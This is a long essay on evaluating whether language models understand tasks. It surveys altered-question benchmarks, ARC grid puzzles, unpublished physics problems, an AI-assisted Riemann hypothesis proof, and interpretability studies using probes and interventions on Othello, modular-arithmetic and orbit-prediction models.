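A model sometimes has the relevant information but doesn't use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, identified the mental states of characters in stories 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the mental state raised the latter figure to 63.2%. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), reasoning models often inferred the rule behind a visual puzzle but failed to apply it to every test case for that puzzle. The best model,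 Qwen3.5-27B, was 63% accurate overall.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty copy of each by deleting a phrase or replacing some words with similar ones. They expected models to accept nearly all the original definitions and miss many of the faults, but most models rejected many of the originals and missed few of the faults.

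| Model | Original definitions accepted | Faulty definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

A program that rejected every definition would get all the faulty ones right and all the correct ones wrong, for an average of 50%, so the high scores in the third column mostly reflect strictness. A test that used only faulty definitions would have made nearly all the models look like experts.

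The study is weaker evidence that the models misunderstand the terms. The prompt printed by Ejaz and colleagues has a place for the definition but not for the term. If the models received nothing else, they had to judge whether a phrase such as "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" was correct without being given the term it was supposed to define. People would find that difficult too, and again no people took the test. Some of the faults in the altered definitions are also debatable. One describes standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs, and the study counts it as wrong because it no longer mentions that the failure is in a primary element. The researchers also sampled cases in which GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected an original definition. They found its criticism coherent in 62% of them, and judged that it was applying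 too strict a standard.

An exam designed for models would need a list of the mistakes that models make, like the list of common-sense beliefs behind the Force Concept Inventory. The list for models would be harder to keep up to date. Physics teachers can expect next year's students to have much the same ideas about trucks and cars as this year's. But a test built around GPT-4o's tendency to contradict itself would have found very few contradictions in o3-mini, which OpenAI released less than a year later.

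## Altered questions and unsolved problems

An examiner who has no list of the mistakes models make can still learn a lot by asking a question, changing it and asking again. Some changes should make no difference. A stone falls the same distance in one second whether Anna or Omar drops it. Other changes should alter the answer in a particular way. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the stone falls 0.8 metres in that second instead of 4.9. EQUATION, the program that computes distances from a formula, needs only a new value for g to handle the Moon. LOOK-UP holds observations made on Earth, so its answer would be wrong.

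A good test uses both sorts of change, those that should alter the answer and those that should not. A system that ignores most of the question will also ignore a change of name, so it will look reliable until it is tested with a change that should alter the answer, such as moving the stone to the Moon. The altered question must also be no harder than the original for someone who understands the subject. Otherwise, a lower score may only reflect the extra difficulty.

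### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use short stories to find out whether children can reason about what other people believe, an ability called theory of mind. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally believes the marble is still there. Children usually begin to get this right at about four.

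Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent versions of GPT-3 solved most stories about characters with false beliefs, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied the same year in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate, and the model correctly predicted this belief. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate.

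Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score. The argument is persuasive for that model, because the story is supposed to test whether the answer depends on what Sam can see, and with the transparent bag the model's answer evidently didn't. Treating every mistake this way would be too strict, since people misread stories too.

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote a new story for each of his alterations. They gave these stories and several older tests to models including GPT-5 and Claude. The reasoning models handled the changes consistently better. Claude was the most useful case because it was the only model in the study whose reasoning the researchers could switch off entirely.

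De Haan and colleagues doubt that the models have acquired a new way of thinking about minds. They find it more plausible that reasoning makes a model more reliable at reaching solutions it was already capable of. On an ability-based account this is still progress, because Ullman's complaint was about reliability.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from nine models on three benchmarks. Within each model family, the reasoning versions always did better on one benchmark and worse on another. The third benchmark, HiToM, has questions about beliefs up to four levels deep (what A thinks B thinks C thinks, and so on). Telling OpenAI's o3 to reason more lowered its HiToM score from 84% to 69%. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation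 harms this sort of reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that some of R1's long wrong answers were cut off. Wherever the settings allowed it, they limited responses to 2,048 tokens, the chunks of text that models process. A token of English averages about four characters, so the limit was roughly 8,000 characters. Another of their results is consistent with this explanation. When they stopped a small model, Qwen3-8B, after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose from 48% to 71%.

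### Arithmetic problems with new details

Changes to arithmetic problems are easier to control, because a computer can work out the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school problems from GSM8K into templates. As *LPDS* (2026) explains, a template keeps the solution steps and leaves blanks for names, numbers and similar details. Models' scores varied with the details filled in, and usually fell when the numbers changed.

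Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding irrelevant clauses to math problems lowered models' scores by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

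Subtracting the small kiwis is a revealing mistake because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count. School problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so using every number usually works on exams, but it can lead to wrong answers when a problem does contain one.

Other versions of the problems are less informative. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) describes variants that add one or two steps to the solution, and reports that all the models it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. But extra steps make a problem harder for anyone. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will solve about 89% of four-step problems and 83% of six-step problems, even if it understands both equally well.

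Even the effect of changing the numbers is doubtful. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment with open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). For five of them, the difference in performance between the original and altered problems disappeared under every prompt. The analysis also included the size of the numbers, since 47 × 86 is harder than 4 × 8 even for a system that understands the story.

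Newer models handle altered questions much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when irrelevant context was added. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models fell to zero when the text was distorted. All the models handled substituted words fairly well, so the distortion probably interfered with reading more than with mathematics. The 2024 verdict reasonably described many models of that year but not the leading models of 2026.

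### Puzzles made of coloured grids

In arithmetic, the examiner changes a familiar problem. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted problems with a new rule each time. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet's reasoning was roughly this:

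1. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task.
2. So a high level of skill may show only how much practice or knowledge its makers supplied.
3. A test of intelligence should therefore measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks.
4. The comparison with people is fair only if the tasks rely on knowledge that everyone has.

For the last step, he restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry.

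*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles based on ARC. By the end of 2024, a preview of o3 had scored 88% on the original ARC puzzles.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether high scores came from the rules the designers intended. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 tasks in ConceptARC and asked for the rule as well as the output grid. One puzzle's intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave essentially that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The models received the grids as digits, with a number for each colour, so Gemini's rule relied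 on numbers that are not visible in the picture. The rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

With text input and access to programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for 76% of tasks, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's right grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. For people the figure was about 7%, but Beger and colleagues could not classify another 19% of the people's rules, mostly because they were unclear or missing. The difference between o3 and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If all of the unclassified rules were also unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

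An unintended rule is not a mistake if it fits everything the solver has seen. This is Kripke's quus problem on a small scale, since three demonstrations are compatible with many rules. The puzzles test whether a system prefers the rules that people would find natural. That preference matters if the system has to work with people or guess what they want, but it matters less in a field such as protein chemistry, where Beger and colleagues accept that nonhuman patterns may be useful.

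More test grids make it easier to catch a rule that works only sometimes. *ConceptARC at Scale* used ten for each of its 1,600 new tasks. The best model got 63% of the individual grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved all ten only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰). If it had solved either all ten grids or none on every task, the figure would have been 63%. So on many tasks, it must have had a rule or procedure that worked for some grids and failed for others.

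The leading systems now score close to the maximum on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues designed to be much harder. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the annual competition scored 91.25% on its hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the winner a year earlier. Another entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents (language models that can use tools) write programs for the transformation, test them against the demonstrations and revise their answers. This testing removes rules that don't fit the demonstrations, like o3's in the puzzle above, but not rules that do fit them, like Gemini's.

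Chollet's first step also applies to his own test, because developers can train systems on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The test puzzles were new to that model, although it had trained on others of the same type.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists use the word *competence* for an underlying ability and *performance* for what someone does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows the rules of chess may still make an illegal move when tired. Beger and colleagues found that many of o3's right answers overstated its grasp of the intended ideas, but that when the models received the puzzles as images, the answers understated their grasp. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of tasks but produced the right grid for only 29%, partly because the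 models misjudged the size of the grids.

The best-known dispute over this distinction concerns Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes

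2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models did well on small puzzles and collapsed to zero on large ones. They also reasoned less as they approached the collapse, although they had room to continue, and giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

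Alex Lawsen made two main objections in a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One was that the models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions could not fit within their limit of 64,000 tokens. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, models did well. The other was that the study had marked models as failing on versions of a river-crossing puzzle that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

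The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about length explains only part of the results. At five tokens a move, fifteen disks would need more than 160,000 tokens, but ten disks would need only about 5,000, and the models already failed there. They probably failed at ten disks because small errors accumulated. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time, and at 99% it will almost never complete them. Yet a person who made one mistake in a hundred moves would still seem to know the method.

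But slips can't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few such crossings in training. If so, part of its skill with the tower came from familiarity. That would also weaken the evidence from Lawsen's short programs, because many textbooks print a program for the Tower of Hanoi.

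ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of ARC, gives a clearer case of performance falling short of ability. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal and the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the test software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal report similar differences for other models.

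| Model | Keeps only the notes it chooses to write | Keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Help during a test can supply the ability that the test is meant to detect. The persona prompt in the Turing test did this to some extent by telling the model how to seem human. But letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no new information about the game, so the higher score is better evidence of what it can work out. The lower score still matters to anyone who plans to use the model without that memory. In the terms of "Does S understand T?", the two columns describe different embedded systems.

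### Calculations that nobody had published

Someone still knows the answer to an altered puzzle. A stronger way to rule out recall is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 such problems, which physicists contributed from current research. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. Every answer is a number, a sequence of numbers or an expression that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it.

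Many of the problems are altered questions at a much higher level. Contributors took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed the conditions. One problem concerns the Page time, roughly the moment when the radiation from a black hole starts to carry information out. The published calculation is for a space-time with five dimensions, and the problem changes this to four. The solver has to adapt the equations, write a program to solve them numerically, and handle the points where they break down. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, with access to the web, used the formulas for five dimensions without making the necessary changes, while Astra answered correctly.

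Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that some answers leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But there is good evidence that leaks don't explain Astra's score. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and their corrected answers agreed with Astra's. A system that had memorised the experts' answers would have repeated those errors. This check would miss any error that Astra and an expert both made, because the answer would have been marked right.

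The experiment therefore makes retrieval of stored answers a very poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out retrieval of methods. Astra did nearly as well without the web, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends an existing result with known techniques. Human physicists also learn techniques from papers, so this is hardly a reason to deny that Astra understands them, though solving these problems doesn't show that Astra could have invented the techniques.

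The researchers also marked only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of physics derivations, points out that a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid. It includes 43 problems that change the theoretical conditions of a published result, and it found both missing arguments and faulty algebra among the failures. An invalid argument would rarely produce a precise number that nobody could guess, so 49 right answers are still strong evidence. But a physicist would need to see the derivation before building on one of the results.

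The physicists' remaining doubts concern abilities the test did not cover. In their experience, agents are poor at replacing an intractable problem with a simpler one that is still interesting. Agents also dwell on details that people find dull when proposing problems. Chandra and colleagues admit they have no measurements of this.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check each step.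 No ordinary paper came with it. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the whole proof.

Asking whether the hypothesis was true would have been a poor test of understanding, because most mathematicians already believed it. But nobody had published a proof, so Claude could not have copied one from its training data. (Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a separate 900-page draft with other mathematicians, who were still working through it when Alpöge made his announcement.) Luck is an even less plausible explanation than recall, because the possible texts as long as Claude's proof vastly outnumber the entries in Block's table of conversations, and almost none of them is a proof of anything.

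The proof does not show what Claude would have done alone. In an account quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge says he thought of combining two quite different ideas that he had seen work together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The S that proved the theorem was therefore a mathematician and a model together, with a proof checker that could reject bad steps. The proof is also a single case that people noticed because it succeeded, so TheoPhysEval is better evidence of how often a model is right, though on much easier problems.

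Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is extraordinary evidence of understanding if T is analytic number theory but almost none if T is the everyday world, so it can't settle the question.

### Whether the proof is correct, and who understands it

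The proof is correct. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library expressed "full confidence" in it. Nobody has to understand the argument to verify it, because the checking programs apply fixed rules to each line and people need only confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

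People do not yet understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge first said the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long. He later said that this was a joke, and that the argument was really about 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a proof which nobody can follow lacks something essential. They argue along these lines:

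1. Proofs are special because they let you see for yourself that a statement is true, without having to trust anyone.
2. They can do this only if people can understand them and share the ideas in them.
3. The usual view is that ordinary proofs work because someone could in principle turn them into formal ones, which makes the formal proof the ideal.
4. But AI systems now produce formal proofs that people cannot understand.
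5. So the ideal should be a proof that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight.

This account of what mathematicians want is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a reason to put "proof" in quotation marks. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the checkers, so believing the theorem requires trusting the software, not taking Alpöge's word for it. The theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether people call the result a proof.

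*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further and holds that even a perfectly sound AI-generated proof has value only insofar as it contributes to what mathematicians do together. That seems too strong. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the results that depended on it are now theorems, even if no one ever learns anything from the proof's 17 million lines.

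The loss that these philosophers describe is still real, and better models may not repair it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that models trained to prove theorems are rewarded mainly for proofs that pass a proof checker, whether or not those proofs are readable. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, wants his profession to give less credit for finding a proof first and more for "digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

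None of this settles whether Claude understands the proof. The fact that people don't understand it doesn't show that Claude doesn't. The proof's length is also weak evidence that Claude doesn't understand it. On Wilkenfeld's account, someone who understands a proof can rebuild it from a few ideas, so a text that is mostly unnecessary suggests a lack of understanding. But Alpöge has said that he let the text grow partly because he found the big number funny.

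Applying the method to other problems gives better evidence of understanding. Hills includes handling similar but not identical cases among the abilities involved in understanding. In the announcement that Borretti quotes, Alpöge wrote that the method extends easily to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions, and that he and Claude had also formalised the arguments. If Claude did most of that work, it passed a demanding version of this test. Mathematicians could learn more by asking Claude which step fails without one of the assumptions, or for an outline short enough to check against the full proof. A good outline would also give people some of the insight that De Toffoli and Duede find missing.

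## Looking inside the system

Another way to find out whether Claude understands its proof would be to examine how Claude produced it. Dr Decode did this with LOOK-UP and EQUATION by reading their code. If understanding means having the right internal structure, as model-based accounts hold, inspecting the system should distinguish a stored table from a rule even when both give the same answers. Inspection would also reveal the table in Block's machine.

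Researchers often call the right structure a world model. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a world model of an epidemic would preserve where people are and how the disease can pass between them.

A trained network has no readable code of this kind. It consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers, the network's activations, change with every input. A layer may have thousands of them, and none is labeled.

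### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Suppose you want to know whether a network registers that a sentence is about a bridge. You run thousands of sentences through the network, record the activations at one layer, and label each record "bridge" or "no bridge". The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, computes

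score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x's are the activations. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive for sentences about bridges and negative for the rest. The network itself doesn't change. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about whether a sentence concerns a bridge.

In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations while it is running and observe the effect on the output. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe one that Anthropic carried out on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activation that appeared when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, in another language or in a picture. When they fixed the pattern's strength at ten times its usual maximum and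 asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

### A board inside an Othello model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. You place a disc so that it traps a line of your opponent's discs between two of your own, and the trapped discs change to your colour. One move can flip many discs, so you can't read who holds which square directly from a list of the moves so far.

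In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves. To check that it wasn't just repeating memorized games, they withheld from training all the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the possible games. The model still predicted legal moves in those games.

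They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes made many mistakes, but slightly more complex probes, which were small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. The model represented each disc as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" meant it belonged to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white, and a linear probe's weighted sum can't express that combination. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that linear probes using the new labels were 90.8% accurate at the first layer and 99.5% at the last.

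Interventions supplied the more important evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that a disc read as the other colour, and the model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is hard to explain unless the model was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found similar board representations in all of them.

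However, the model used more than the board. Nanda and colleagues saw signs that it relied on the board less in the last few moves of a game. According to Beckmann and Queloz, other researchers found many narrow rules in the same model, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player takes A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

### From a memorised table to a rule

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. Nanda and a different group of colleagues trained a small network to do it on a clock with 113 hours, in an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail. The addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and the network trained on only some of them. At first, like LOOK-UP, it got the training sums right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose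 sharply to nearly 100%.

The researchers worked out how it did this from its weights. The network converts each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. It then adds the angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A full turn returns to the starting point, so the network never has to work out a remainder. It gives each possible answer c the score

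cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. For 55 + 71 the right answer is 13. But for any single k, two wrong answers score 0.998, which is nearly as good. When k is 1 they are 12 and 14, and when k is 2 they are 69 and 70. The network adds the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

To follow the change, the researchers disabled this mechanism at different points in training and measured how well the rest of the network did. They also disabled the rest and measured how well the mechanism did alone. The mechanism had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose only as training removed those answers, because the researchers had added a penalty for large weights. Networks trained without such a penalty did not switch from memorised answers to the general method.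 This fits the argument that pressure to pass a test favours a general method only if there is also pressure against storing answers.

The experiment is also better evidence against Kripke's sceptic than any set of test scores could be, because the researchers could say which rule the network was following and why it gave the right answer to sums it had not been trained on.

### Three levels of understanding

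Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to say what to look for under a model-based account of understanding. They take understanding something to mean seeing how things are connected, and distinguish three levels of understanding by what the model connects.

| Level | What the model connects | Mechanism it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or appearances of one thing | A feature, meaning a direction among the activations that corresponds to the thing however the input presents it | The Golden Gate Bridge |
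| State-of-the-world | Features with one another, as facts | Weights that link one feature to another or, for changing situations, a representation that the model updates as it goes | The bridge is in San Francisco; the Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A circuit, meaning a part of the network that computes the answers instead of storing them | Modular addition |

They add that a feature should count as a representation only if it helps cause the model's behaviour. They think the case for all three levels is strong enough to reject the view that language models only match surface patterns.

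However, they also find that a large model rarely uses only one mechanism for a task. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92 while others work out its last digits, and together they give 95. In some models, mechanisms that respond to whether the premises sound plausible override a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relied on a unifying principle or on many shallow tricks.

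They also doubted that language models could find a new principle while solving a problem, and cited the ARC puzzles as evidence. The leading systems have since scored high enough on those puzzles that they no longer support that part of the argument.

### Impossible streets in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models had formed a world model of Manhattan, whose street map is known. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained the models to predict the next direction. They trained one model on the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides, and another on random walks through the streets.

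Nearly every turn the models chose was legal, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds. The researchers imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

They therefore added two tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, and a continuation is possible after only one of them, the model should allow it after that route and not the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

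| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Linear probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same situation, same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Different situations, differences recognised | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |

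The researchers then drew the map that the models' routes implied. When a route used a street that doesn't exist, their program added it to the map wherever it made the rest of the route work best. The map for the random-walk model had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross other streets. Occasional errors don't explain these flaws, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

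The researchers drew the map from the model's outputs, and the model itself may not contain a map at all. The test of matching continuations is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one route, and failed the model if it gave too low a probability to any single turn in them after the other route. If each continuation had 50 turns, a model with an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of error at each turn would fail 53% of the time.

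The random-walk model, whose map contained the impossible streets, still handled detours well. It produced valid routes 97% of the time even when half of its turns were random. The other model almost always failed once a tenth of its turns were random, although a probe could read its position with 91% accuracy. A high probe score was therefore a poor guide to whether a model could handle detours.

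The same tests separated two Othello models that had looked similar on the usual tests. When different move orders led to the same board, the model trained on computer-generated games treated them alike 98% of the time, while a model trained on championship games almost never did. When 10% of moves were replaced at random, the first model played 97% of games legally and the second played 5% legally. Beckmann and Queloz had cited the championship model as evidence of a more connected grasp of the board, because squares far from a move influenced its choice. That influence may have come more from the habits of expert players than from a better grasp of the board.

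### Kepler or Newton

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that could predict orbits had also acquired Newton's law. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect.

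The researchers trained the network a little further, this time to output the force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that already had Newton's law would extrapolate correctly from a few examples. They chose this over an ordinary probe because many properties may be readable from a network, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. The network's force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, which doesn't involve distance.

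Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reply that the further training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment with a linear probe on the unchanged network. Its estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe of the raw positions alone. After the further training, the correlation was 0.05. That training used stars of only one mass, so it put little pressure on the network to preserve a law that applies to all masses.

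Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original network's design. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. They then measured how well linear probes could read two kinds of property from the networks, using R², on which 1 is perfect.

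| Past positions available | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better predictions, so a benchmark of predicted positions would have ranked it above the Newtonian one, much as Dr Benchmark's assessment ranked LOOK-UP above EQUATION.

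Both replies are good reasons to doubt that the original network knew nothing about force. But a readable force is weaker evidence of Newtonian mechanics than it seems. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion approximately satisfies

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Acceleration is force per unit of mass, and this equation expresses it as a weighted sum of three positions. Suppose a network predicts the next position by fitting an ellipse. If its activations contain that prediction and the last two positions in a simple form, a linear probe can read the acceleration from them, even though the network never used it. This may be why force could be read fairly well even from the Keplerian network. A better test would be to change the force represented in the network's activations and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

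### What control tasks and interventions leave open

A probe's accuracy is another test score and can mislead in similar ways, even though researchers looked inside systems to avoid the problem that a system can pass a test without understanding.

A powerful probe may learn the property itself. In principle, a large enough probe could work out the Othello board from the list of moves, even if the model had never represented the board. Internò and colleagues found a case of this problem in a simulation of exploding stars. Their network predicted the explosions badly, and a linear probe could barely read the energy from it, with a correlation of about 0.2. When they retrained the whole network to output the energy, the correlation rose to 0.71. Anyone who saw only the second figure might have credited the original network with knowledge that came from the retraining.

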